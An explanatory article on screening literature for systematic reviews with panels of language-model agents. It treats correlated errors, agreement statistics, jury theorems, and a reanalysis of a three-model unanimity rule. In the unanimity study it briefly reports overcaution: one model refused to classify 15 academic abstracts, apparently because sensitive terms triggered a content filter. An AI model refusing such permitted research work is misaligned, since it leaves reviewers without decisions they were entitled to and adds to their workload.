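# Disagreement between language-model agents as a sign of unreliable decisions in literature screening

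## How people and language models screen papers

A systematic review finds, selects and combines all the research on one question by rules set in advance. Doctors and the bodies that write treatment guidelines give such reviews more weight than any single trial, and researchers in education, psychology and software engineering now write them as well. Reviewers first set inclusion and exclusion criteria, which state what a study must cover to be included. They then search bibliographic databases with deliberately broad queries and remove the duplicates. This leaves a long list of records, each usually just a title and an abstract. In screening, someone reads every record and decides whether the study may meet the criteria. The records that pass go to full-text assessment, where reviewers read the whole paper and make the final decision.

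Since 2023, researchers have tried using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to screen papers. A model needs no training on the particular review. It receives the review's criteria in ordinary language along with a record, and returns a decision. Some review teams run several agents, each a model with a prompt and tools, that judge every record independently. The team accepts the decisions the agents agree on, and people check only the records on which they disagree. This saves a great deal of work, but it is safe only if most of the wrong decisions are among the disagreements, because nobody checks a mistake that all the agents make.

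### Few relevant records among thousands

Medical searches return the most records for each paper that a review includes. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, repeated the searches behind all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the database of Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews and sets standards for them. The search for a review on how stroke units take up new recommendations returned 20,319 records, and the review included 7 of them. For a review of blood thinners in COVID-19 patients outside hospital, the counts were 17,380 and 5. Other fields vary more. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, use 34,528 records from 24 published reviews, of which the original reviewers had included 12%.

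*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 67 weeks from the start of a medical review to its publication, with screening taking up to a fifth of the work. At two records a minute, a person needs 83 hours to screen 10,000 records. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the same job at about three and a half minutes and $41 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

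Speed alone is not enough to judge a screening method, because wrong exclusions do more harm than wrong inclusions. Reviewers spend time fetching and reading a wrongly included paper, but they catch the error at the full-text stage. Nobody reads a wrongly excluded paper, so its findings never enter the review. When only five or seven studies answer the review's question, losing one can change the result. For this reason, Cochrane asks that any tool replacing human screeners find 99% of the relevant records, according to Sandner, Fontana and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, though some researchers accept 95%.

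### Scoring a screener and scoring agreement

In an invented example, agents A and B each screen all 1,000 records in a review. Twenty of the records are relevant according to the reference standard, which is the set of decisions, usually made by human reviewers, that researchers score agents against.

| Decisions | Relevant | Irrelevant | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 10 | 10 | 20 |
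| Only A keeps | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Only B keeps | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Both exclude | 2 | 918 | 920 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Agent A keeps 14 of the 20 relevant records and 36 of the 980 irrelevant ones. Sensitivity, often called recall, is the share of relevant records that an agent keeps, so A's sensitivity is 14/20, or 70%. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it excludes, here 944/980, or 96%. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant, here 14/50, or 28%. Agent B has the same scores.

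Precision depends heavily on how rare the relevant records are. Sanghera and colleagues first tested their models on 800 records, a third of them relevant, and found precision between 46% and 93%. On the full search results of 119,695 records, only a tiny fraction of them relevant, the best combinations of model and prompt had precision between 0.4% and 9.6%.

Accuracy is close to useless here because an agent that excluded every record would be right about 980 in 1,000, while Agent A is right about 958. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) addresses this by using all four counts: true positives (TP, relevant and kept), true negatives (TN, irrelevant and excluded), false positives (FP, irrelevant but kept) and false negatives (FN, relevant but excluded).

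MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The coefficient equals 1 for a perfect screener and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Agent A scores 0.43. The coefficient is undefined for the agent that excludes everything, because the denominator is zero.

Agreement between agents has the same weakness as accuracy. A and B make the same decision on 940 of the 1,000 records, or 94%, but 920 of those are joint exclusions, most of them easy. They agree on only 12 of the 20 relevant records, and both wrongly exclude two of those 12. Comparing the agents' decisions doesn't distinguish these two shared misses from the 918 correct joint exclusions.

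Statisticians therefore correct agreement for chance. Two agents that each kept a random 5% of the list would already agree on 90.5% of records (0.05² + 0.95²). Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above that level by the maximum possible above it. For A and B, that is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle any number of raters and missing decisions, is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected if the same decisions were shuffled at random. For A and B, that is 1 − 0.06/0.095, again 0.37.

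Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of records the agents keep. Here chance agreement is 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.93.

So one set of decisions scores 0.37 or 0.93 depending on the measure. Huotala and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can fall towards zero in reviews where nearly all decisions go one way, even if the agents rarely differ. AC1 is a reasonable choice for measuring how alike two agents are on a typical record, but a high value doesn't show that they judge the relevant records correctly. Two agents that excluded everything would have an AC1 of exactly 1. In practice, nine models had a mean pairwise AC1 of 0.864 on the full set of software-engineering records, while each of them missed between 34% and 58% of the relevant papers.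 As Huotala and colleagues point out, high agreement may mean that models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes.

### Two people for every record

Most international organisations in the field of systematic reviews recommend that two people screen every record independently, as *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* notes, although one screener takes about 60% less time. Practice on disagreements varies. In the reviews that *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* examined, a record went on to full-text screening if either reviewer voted to include it. The two reviewers had to reach consensus or call in a third person only at the full-text stage.

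The sensitivities usually quoted for screening, 87% with one screener and 97% with two, come from a randomised trial by Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. It ran on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform for volunteers. After a training exercise, 280 participants received 100 abstracts each, on either a drug topic or a public-health topic, and made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts. Two published reviews served as the reference standard. Sensitivity was 86.6% for one screener (95% confidence interval 80.6 to 91.2) and 97.5% for two (95.1 to 98.8). Specificity fell from 79.2% to 68.7% because pairs let through more irrelevant records. If two people's misses were independent, pairs would miss 1.8% of relevant studies (13.4% of 13.4%), which is close to the 2.5% they did miss.

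In *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019) found only four evaluations, covering 23 single screenings. The median share of missed studies was 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%. They concluded that single screening is not equivalent to double screening, though one experienced screener may be enough for a rapid review. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites an earlier evaluation in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in three of six screenings. More recently, a Cochrane volunteer crowd found 109 of the 123 eligible studies (89%) for the living review *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*. The three researchers who screened the balanced set for Sanghera and colleagues found between 72% and 78% of the eligible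 studies.

Screeners miss more eligible papers when the topic is harder. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), a lead reviewer and a team of four trained assistants both screened the same 1,131 records on how people read meaning into one another's gaze. The lead reviewer kept 82.9% of the eligible records and the team kept 82.3%. Together they kept 98.1%. This combined figure is inflated because the researchers checked the full text only of records that at least one of four screeners, two human and two machine, had kept, so an eligible paper that all four excluded does not count as a miss.

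Panels of models copy the custom of having two people screen each record. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of software that analyses student evaluations of teaching, used a DeepSeek model and a Mistral model to assess each abstract without access to each other's output, and sent disagreements to people. Its authors also labelled by hand a sample of 221 of the 1,105 records with abstracts, and warned that models "may exhibit correlated failure patterns". Whether the screeners are people or models, a record that both exclude is dropped from the review. This works for people because two of them seldom overlook the same paper, but the same can't be assumed of two models.

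### How well single models screen

Published results for single models range from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Sandner and colleagues collected 14 approaches in a June 2024 search, and these mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Several exceeded 95% sensitivity, but none consistently reached 99%. A year later, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of each on a Cochrane review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks. With 100 records in each prompt, sensitivity was 95–100% and specificity was 93–98%. The test favoured the models, because 651 of the 790 records were what the researchers call easy exclusions, and the published review may have been in the models' training data.

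GPT-5.4 did worse on the gaze records of Figalová and colleagues. It kept 82.6% of the eligible records when it received them in files of about 100, level with either human workflow, but only 66.8% when it received all 1,131 records in one file.

The worst figures come from software engineering. Huotala and colleagues tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a sample of 1,726 records. Each missed between 52% and 67% of the relevant papers, while seven older models had missed 36% to 59%. The newer models are stricter, but not worse at telling relevant papers from irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of all 15 models, at 0.46. Of the papers it kept, 75% were relevant (precision), but it kept only 38% of the relevant papers (sensitivity).

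In November 2026 Li and colleagues reported much better results with even newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5. They used three topics in materials science, with 200 to 440 expert-labelled records per topic. Seven of 11 models had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) above 0.90 on every topic, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Sensitivity matters more for screening. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two reported F scores, which combine precision and sensitivity with different weights, imply a sensitivity of roughly 94% for machine learning in concrete research, 98% for simulations of flow through nanopores and 88% for lithium extraction, where it missed about one relevant paper in eight. Relevant records were also rarest in the lithium topic, where the model classified 0.59% of the search results as relevant.

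Differences in the material explain more of this gap than progress between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which can hardly account for one so wide. In the software-engineering reviews, the share of relevant papers missed, averaged over nine models, ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another, and Huotala and colleagues found larger differences between reviews than between models. Experts and models applied the same criteria in the materials-science test, whereas the software-engineering criteria came from published reviews. Some of these concerned the year or place of publication, which an abstract rarely gives, and others combined several conditions in one sentence or relied on vague phrases. Rewriting the criteria of seven difficult reviews lowered the average share of missed papers only from 88% to 83%. Some of what remains may be due to errors in the human decisions.

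A sensitivity figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and review. A team screening papers on another topic can infer little about the sensitivity it will get from a figure of 98% in a paper about nanopores.

### Where disagreement comes from

Agents can disagree because they are different models, but even models from different companies may make similar decisions. In the full software-engineering comparison, the two models that agreed most, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus, come from different companies and had an AC1 of 0.938.

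Two runs of the same model can also disagree. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice on the gaze records with the same instructions and files. Sensitivity was nearly the same in both runs, but their decisions differed on 94 of the 1,131 records. Of the 316 eligible records, 29 were kept in only one run, and comparing the runs would have flagged them. Neither run kept another 40, so the comparison would not have flagged those.

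Prompts are a larger source of variation. Adam and colleagues wrote 515 prompts and tested each with three open models from Meta and Mistral on four medical reviews. Average sensitivity ranged from 35.6% to 98.8% across prompts. If one agent has a strict prompt and its partner a lenient one, they will disagree on every record that falls between the two thresholds, and this disagreement reflects the prompts more than the record. The file format also affects decisions. GPT-5.4's decisions with separate files matched its decisions with a single file on 82.5% of the gaze records, while Gemini 3's matched on 62.4%.

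Finally, a team can give its agents different roles. Some systems that Sandner and colleagues describe send each criterion to the model in a separate request and exclude the record if it fails any of them. Others might have one agent criticise another's decision. An agent told to find fault will usually find some, so part of the disagreement comes from the design. A count of disagreements is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these arrangements produced it.

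### What makes a record hard

People who defend the human queue often say that it collects the hard cases. "Hard" can mean at least three things here, and disagreement between agents does not track them equally well. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) traces the cases where models depart from a human consensus to abstracts that leave out key information, terms with blurred boundaries, models that give a keyword too much weight, and human error. Invented records for the gaze review can illustrate each meaning. The review's criteria admitted studies of robots if they examined how people interpret a robot's gaze, and excluded evaluations of technology and research on child development.

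A record can be hard to screen because reviewers interpret it differently. Suppose a study tests whether shoppers trust a robot assistant more when it looks at them. One careful reviewer might consider it a study of how people interpret gaze, while another considers it a product test. Such disagreements were common in the real review, where the lead reviewer and the assistants agreed on only 72.8% of records.

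A record can also be hard to screen because its abstract lacks the information needed to decide. The abstract of an experiment on eye contact may mention "participants" without giving their ages. If they are small children, the study should be excluded, but only the full text would show this. Having five models read the abstract adds nothing, and the right decision is to keep the record. Figalová and colleagues gave both people and models an "unclear" option for such cases.

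A record can also be hard only for models. For example, an abstract on how listeners work out which of them a speaker is addressing might describe where the speaker looks without using the word "gaze". A psychologist in the field would recognise the topic at once, but a model that relies on keywords may exclude the record. If every model on the panel does the same, the record never reaches the queue.

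## How shared errors weaken the warning

False agreement occurs when every agent makes the same wrong decision. The most harmful kind is a shared miss, in which every agent excludes a relevant record. The number of shared misses depends on how often each agent misses relevant records and how often the agents miss the same ones.

### The arithmetic for two agents

Let p1 and p2 be the shares of relevant records that two agents wrongly exclude. If their errors are independent, they both miss p1 × p2 of the relevant records. If not, the rate of joint error differs from p1 × p2 by an amount that statisticians call the covariance. The error correlation r is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two agents' errors, and an error that occurs with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives the false-agreement rate, FA:

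FA = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the formula in this form and applies it to pairs of models that judge whether claims are true, counting only false claims that both models accept. In screening, the corresponding errors are relevant records that both agents exclude.

Suppose a review has 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant. Each of two agents is wrong on 10% of the relevant records and 10% of the irrelevant ones, and people correctly decide every record in the human queue. If the agents' errors are independent, FA is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so both agents miss 2 of the 200 relevant records. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 18% of records (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so 1,800 go to people. If the errors are correlated with r = 0.4, FA rises to 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%.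 Both agents then miss about 9 relevant records, and the queue falls to 1,080.

| Error correlation | Relevant records both miss | Human queue | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1,800 | 99.0% |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 1,440 | 97.2% |
| 0.4 | 9.2 | 1,080 | 95.4% |
| 0.6 | 12.8 | 720 | 93.6% |
| 0.8 | 16.4 | 360 | 91.8% |
| 1 | 20.0 | 0 | 90.0% |

The agents are equally accurate in every row. A team that compared the pairs by workload would still prefer the pairs with correlated errors, because at r = 0.4 people have 40% fewer records to check than with independent errors. But more misses go undetected, and in this example the review's sensitivity falls from the 99% that Cochrane asks for to about 95%.

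Reviewers can't tell from the queue how many relevant records both agents missed. Relevant records make up 2% of the queue at every correlation below 1. The queue's size doesn't settle the question either, because two agents with independent errors at a rate of 5.7% would also send 1,080 records to people, but would share less than one miss on average instead of nine.

Shared errors also add full-text assessment, which offsets part of the labour saved earlier. With independent errors, both agents wrongly keep 98 irrelevant records. At r = 0.4 they wrongly keep 451, and people have to assess the full text of each one. A team that finds mostly irrelevant papers among the records both agents kept learns that its agents make the same wrong inclusions, but not how many wrong exclusions they share.

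A correlation of 0.4 is not extreme. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 between nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Among the screening results described earlier, the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues implies a correlation of about 0.06 for pairs of human screeners, though with a wide margin of error, and the two runs of GPT-5.4 on the gaze records imply one of about 0.68.

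A team that measures r has to use only the relevant records. Agents A and B in the earlier example of 1,000 records have an error correlation of 0.25 over the whole list, but only 0.05 on the 20 relevant records. As with raw agreement, the irrelevant records dominate the overall figure. It could also be low in a case where the agents missed the same relevant papers.

### How far errors can overlap

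The error rates alone set limits on false agreement, which statisticians know as the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p1, p2)

Two agents can't share more errors than the better one makes, so that number is the upper bound. The lower bound is zero unless their error rates add up to more than 100%, which makes some overlap unavoidable. In the example of 10,000 records, the agents could share anywhere from 0 to 20 misses. But two agents that each miss 60% of relevant papers, as some 2026 models did in software engineering, must miss at least 20% of the relevant papers in common, however different the agents are.

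Between the bounds, accuracy says little about the overlap. Gorbett and colleagues give the case of error rates of 10% and 5%, where false agreement is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the better model's errors are all shared. They also define coverage, the share of the better agent's errors that the other agent exposes by disagreeing:

C = 1 − FA / min(p1, p2)

In the screening example, coverage is 90% with independent errors and 54% at r = 0.4. When the agents' error rates differ, coverage can reach zero well before r reaches 1. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the highest possible correlation is 0.69. At that value the weaker agent repeats every error of the better one, so it would be wrong to read 0.69 as partial independence.

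Choosing a less similar partner doesn't always help, because that partner may also be less accurate. Suppose the team replaces one agent with another that errs on 20% of records but whose errors correlate at only 0.2 with the remaining agent's. Shared misses fall from 9.2 to 8.8, while the queue nearly doubles, from 1,080 records to 2,120. Halving both original agents' error rates to 5%, with the correlation still at 0.4, would cut shared misses to 4.3.

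### Panels of three, five and nine

The case for larger panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, that each has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that they err independently. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority of an odd-sized group is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. If each agent is right 90% of the time, the majority in a panel of three is right 97.2% of the time, in a panel of five 99.1% and in a panel of nine 99.9%.

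Unanimity would be even stronger evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* gives the probability that a majority is right once the votes are in, and that probability depends only on the majority's margin.

In this 2026 paper's example, 14 independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. By the same rule, three independent agents with 90% accuracy would be right in 99.9% of their unanimous decisions.

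The weak assumption is that agents err independently. Agents that never see each other's output can still make the same mistakes, because common causes such as shared evidence make votes correlate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Screening agents read the same abstract and criteria, and they have learned from much of the same text. If some abstracts mislead most agents, adding more agents doesn't bring the majority's accuracy to 100%, because the majority of a larger panel is even more likely to be wrong on those abstracts.

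The effective number of votes expresses this loss as a panel size. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives it from the variance of the number of correct votes. For k agents with accuracy a, that variance is k·a(1 − a) if they are independent and 1 + (k − 1)r times as large if every pair has error correlation r. The average vote of the correlated panel therefore varies as much as that of a smaller independent panel with this many members:

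effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, the result approaches a ceiling of 1/r, which is 2.5 votes at r = 0.4.

For three agents, Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, also derives the accuracy of the majority:

M = a(a + r(1 − a))(3 − 2a + r(2a − 1)) / (1 + r)

The accuracy of a three-agent majority vote falls from Condorcet's value, 3a² − 2a³, at r = 0 to the accuracy of a single agent at r = 1. The formula assumes that the difficulty of records follows a beta distribution and that agents err independently on records of equal difficulty. The last column below applies the same assumptions to five and nine agents.

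| Agents | Majority right, independent errors | Effective votes, r = 0.4 | Majority right, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.2% | 1.67 | 91.9% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 1.92 | 92.5% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 2.14 | 92.9% |

Increasing the number of correlated agents from three to nine adds half an effective vote and one percentage point of accuracy. Unanimous decisions are also much less reliable when errors are correlated. Under the same assumption, 3.4% of the unanimous decisions of three agents are wrong, compared with 0.14% if their errors were independent.

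A team that accepts only unanimous decisions needs to know how often all its agents miss the same paper, and for three or more agents, the correlations between pairs don't determine this. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that panels with identical error rates and pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their agents are wrong together. In the screening example, if difficulty follows Zhang's smooth curve, three agents share 5.7 misses, five share 3.0 and nine share 1.4. Suppose instead that every agent misses the same 8.5 or so of the 200 relevant records and independently misses 6% of the rest. Each agent still misses 10% overall and each pair still correlates at 0.4, but nine agents now share about 8.5 misses. Going from two agents to nine then recovers less than one more relevant paper, while the queue for human screening grows from 1,080 records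 to about 4,100 if irrelevant records follow the same pattern.

Some evidence suggests that models all fail together more often than expected from their pairwise correlations. Chen found that all 67 models were wrong on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice the expected rate.

### Yes/no answers and open answers

A screening decision is either keep or exclude, so two agents that are both wrong must agree. On a question with many possible answers, they can both be wrong and still disagree. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, multiply the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, by the probability that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. In a keep-or-exclude decision, the second probability is always 1.

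Kohli's experiment shows that a third answer option can make shared errors easier to detect. The nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these but disagreed on the other 22, which could therefore be flagged. With a yes/no question, all nine would have given the same wrong answer on all 51, so there would have been no disagreement to flag.

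A vote is also more reliable when errors are spread across several wrong options. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) extend the jury theorem to more than two options and show that the correct one can win even if each voter is right less than half the time. If 1,001 independent voters each have a 40% chance of choosing the correct option and 35% and 25% chances of choosing two wrong ones, the correct option gets the most votes 96.5% of the time. With only two options, voters who were right 40% of the time would almost certainly choose the wrong one.

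More options don't guarantee that errors scatter, though. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test in which the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Open questions can also be harder. When Chen gave a group of models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, there were 10 that every model got wrong. An open format therefore makes some joint errors visible but may also produce more of them.

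A review team could get some of this benefit by asking each agent to name the criterion a record fails. If one agent excludes the shopping-robot study because it is a product test and another because it has nothing to do with gaze, at least one of them has probably misread something. Comparing reasons would make the queue longer, since agents can also give different reasons for excluding a record that fails several criteria.

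### What the queue catches and what it leaves out

Calling disagreement a good warning can mean that many disagreements involve errors, or that most errors cause disagreement. A study can find that the first is true even when most errors go unflagged.

When two agents make a yes/no decision, every disagreement contains an error, because one agent must be wrong by the reference standard. In the screening example at r = 0.8, Agent 1 is wrong on half of the 360 disputed records and on 8.5% of the undisputed ones. A study comparing these rates could correctly report that errors are about six times as common where the agents disagree. Yet only 180 of Agent 1's 1,000 errors are among the disputed records, and the other agent catches fewer than four of the 20 relevant papers that Agent 1 misses.

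Most of the errors the queue does catch are easy to fix anyway. At r = 0.4, all but 22 of the 1,080 disputed records are irrelevant ones that one agent wrongly kept, and people would have removed those at the full-text stage.

Disagreement can flag most of the majority's errors but still leave people with many records to check. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was wrong on 36.9% of disputed items and 9.1% of unanimous ones. Disputed items contained about 90% of the majority's errors, but they also made up 68% of all items. At that rate, a review team that sent every disputed record to people would send 6,800 of its 10,000 records.

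To answer the second question, researchers have to identify the relevant papers that the agents missed, including those that every agent excluded, and calculate what share of them reached the queue. This requires checking records that no agent flagged, either against a trusted reference standard or by having people read a sample of those records.

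## Accepting only unanimous decisions: three models on six datasets

Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, tested a panel of three models that each judge every record. The team accepts a decision only if all three models make it, and people decide the rest. For the test, they had human decisions for the records on which the models agreed as well as the disputed ones. They required unanimity because single models had given weak results. In 30 earlier results that they reanalysed, on average fewer than one in three of the records a model kept were relevant, and Krippendorff's alpha between model and human decisions was below 0.67 in all but one.

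### From the calibration sample to the final decisions

The paper applied the procedure to its own review of 2,514 records. Three people (an expert on the subject, a methodologist and a research assistant) first screened 249 records independently. Their alpha was only 0.48, so they discussed the disagreements, tightened the criteria and screened another 222, with an alpha of 0.82. They then settled every remaining disagreement. The resulting 471 consensus decisions, covering 19% of the list, formed the calibration sample.

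Next they turned the criteria into a prompt, ran GPT-4 on the calibration sample and compared its answers with the consensus. They revised the prompt until alpha and F1 both exceeded 0.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is high only when both are. This took 22 rounds, which they call "rather extreme" and attribute to not having read the literature on prompt writing. They then gave the final prompt to Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini Pro 1.0, which judged the same records without seeing any other decisions.

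The team then recalculates alpha and F1 using only the records on which all three models agree. If alpha is below 0.8 or F1 is below 0.9, the team stops using the models and screens the whole list by hand, having lost a few hours and a little money.

The models passed the authors' review, so they screened the other 2,043 records, for about $100. They agreed on 1,647, and the team accepted those decisions. People decided the remaining 396, including 15 that Gemini had refused to classify, apparently because terms such as "incest" and "child trafficking" triggered a content filter.

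By default, two people screen the human queue. The authors chose an option that takes less human work, in which the models' majority vote replaces the second person. The assistant screened the 396 records without seeing the models' answers, and the expert helped to decide the 120 on which the assistant and the majority differed. Nobody else read the other 276, so no further check could catch a mistake that the assistant shared with two of the models.

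The authors report a reduction of over 70% in human decisions, from the 5,028 that two people would make on the full list to 1,458. The lower figure includes only two people's decisions on the calibration sample, although three people screened it. Including the third person's decisions brings the total to 1,929 and the reduction to 62%.

### Results on the six datasets

Hilkenmeier and colleagues also reanalysed four datasets for which other researchers had published each model's answers. Three came from *Evaluating the effectiveness of large language models in abstract screening* (Li, Sun and Tan, 2024), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Both papers label the underlying reviews by first author. Bannach-Brown covers animal models of depression, Meijboom covers patients with rheumatic disease who go back to the drug etanercept after trying a near-copy, and Menon covers the quality of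 systematic reviews in environmental health. The fourth dataset, on measles, came from *Enhancing Evidence Synthesis Efficiency* (Hu, Tomini and colleagues, 2025), and its three models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The last two datasets came from Hilkenmeier and colleagues' own review: the calibration sample and nearly the whole list.

| Dataset | Records | All three agree | Sensitivity, majority vote | Sensitivity, agreed records | Precision, majority vote | Precision, agreed records |
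|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown | 200 | 79% | 96% | 97% | 88% | 96% |
| Meijboom | 132 | 57% | 100% | 100% | 46% | 64% |
| Menon | 173 | 61% | 81% | 85% | 91% | 100% |
| Measles | 1,998 | 82% | 84% | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| Own review, calibration sample | 471 | 85% | 92% | 98% | 78% | 92% |
| Own review, all records | 2,499 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 58% | 84% |

Precision was higher among the agreed records in every dataset, and sensitivity was higher in all but Meijboom, where it was already 100%. However, the precision figures for the first three datasets are inflated because Li, Sun and Tan kept up to 100 relevant records from each review but only 100 irrelevant ones. Relevant records therefore made up 24% to 50% of the samples, compared with 5% to 15% of the full reviews, which raises precision but doesn't affect sensitivity. If the models wrongly included irrelevant records at the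 same rate on the full lists, precision among the agreed records would fall from 96% to about 80% for Bannach-Brown and from 64% to about 23% for Meijboom.

### Errors among the disputed records

In the calibration sample, the three models agreed on 402 of the 471 records. They were wrong on 5 of those, keeping 4 irrelevant records and excluding 1 relevant one.

The paper doesn't give the number of majority-vote errors among the 69 disputed records, but it can be calculated from the published results. The majority vote was 95% accurate on all 471 records, which means it made 22 to 25 errors. Five of these are the errors already counted among the unanimous decisions, because the majority vote is the unanimous decision when all three models agree. The other 17 to 20 were among the disputed records. Only a total of 22 errors fits the published precision, sensitivity, F1 and alpha together, which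 puts the number among the disputed records at 17.

So the majority was wrong on about 25% of the disputed records (17 of 69) and 1.2% of the agreed ones (5 of 402). By the same derivation, it missed 5 relevant papers, 4 of which were disputed. People who read only the disputed records, 15% of the sample, would have seen 77% of the majority's errors and all but one of its misses.

The contrast is similar in the rest of the review, for which the figures come directly from the paper. The research assistant, who screened both groups, disagreed with the majority vote on 30% of the 396 records that divided the models, and with the unanimous decision on 2.5% of the 1,647 records on which they agreed. In this review, disagreement among these models was a good indicator of where the errors were.

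### Relevant papers that all three models excluded

Two of the reanalysed datasets look worse. Among the records on which all three models agreed, sensitivity was 85% for Menon and 88% for measles, so the models had excluded 15% and 12% of the relevant papers in those records.

For these datasets, the paper gives only rates rounded to two decimals, so the number of shared misses has to be calculated from them. For Menon, precision was 100%, so the models kept no irrelevant records and every error was a miss. An accuracy of 96% on 106 agreed records means 4 errors. With 4 misses, a sensitivity of 85% implies 26 or 27 relevant records, and only 26 fits the published alpha of 0.89.

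For the measles dataset, an accuracy of 94% on 1,633 agreed records means roughly 90 to 106 errors. The precision and sensitivity imply that nearly two-thirds of these were relevant papers that all three models excluded. That is about 60 papers, though rounding allows anything from the mid-50s to about 70.

Hilkenmeier and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.84 and an alpha of 0.76 for the majority vote on Menon, but these figures are inconsistent. With two categories, chance disagreement can hardly exceed one half, so an accuracy of 0.84 limits alpha to about 0.69. Li, Sun and Tan report an accuracy of 0.884 for the same vote, with a sensitivity of 0.808 and a specificity of 0.940. On 73 relevant and 100 irrelevant records, those rates correspond to 14 misses and 6 wrong inclusions, which give an accuracy of 0.88 and an alpha of 0.76. The 0.84 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.88, and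 the alpha is correct.

These counts allow us to judge the unanimity rule as a complete procedure, including human review of the queue. Sensitivity among the agreed records understates the share of relevant papers a review would find, because people would recover some from the queue. The last column below assumes that they recover every relevant paper in the queue. The counts of misses are calculated from other figures, except for the one miss in the calibration sample and the two in the full list.

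| Dataset | Relevant records | Missed by majority vote | Missed by all three | Final sensitivity if people make no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bannach-Brown | 100 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 97% |
| Meijboom | 32 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Menon | 73 | 14 | 4 | 95% |
| Measles | about 750 | about 120 | about 60 | about 92% |
| Own review, calibration sample | 65 or 66 | 5 | 1 | 98% |
| Own review, all records | about 270 | about 19 | 2 | 99% |

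The queue is useful in most of these datasets. In Menon it raises the best possible sensitivity from 81% to 95%, because the models disagreed on 10 of the 14 papers that the majority missed. But the share of missed papers that the models disagreed on varies a great deal between reviews. It was about half for measles and at most one in four for Bannach-Brown, where every model rejected at least three of the three or four papers that the majority missed.

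The share of records on which the models agree does not predict this. Hilkenmeier and colleagues expect topics with ambiguous criteria to produce more disagreement and therefore a longer queue, which would protect against errors on difficult material. Menon fits that expectation, with agreement on only 61% of records, but measles does not. The models agreed on 82% of records in both the measles dataset and the authors' own list, yet together they missed about 8% of the relevant measles papers and under 1% of the relevant papers in the authors' list.

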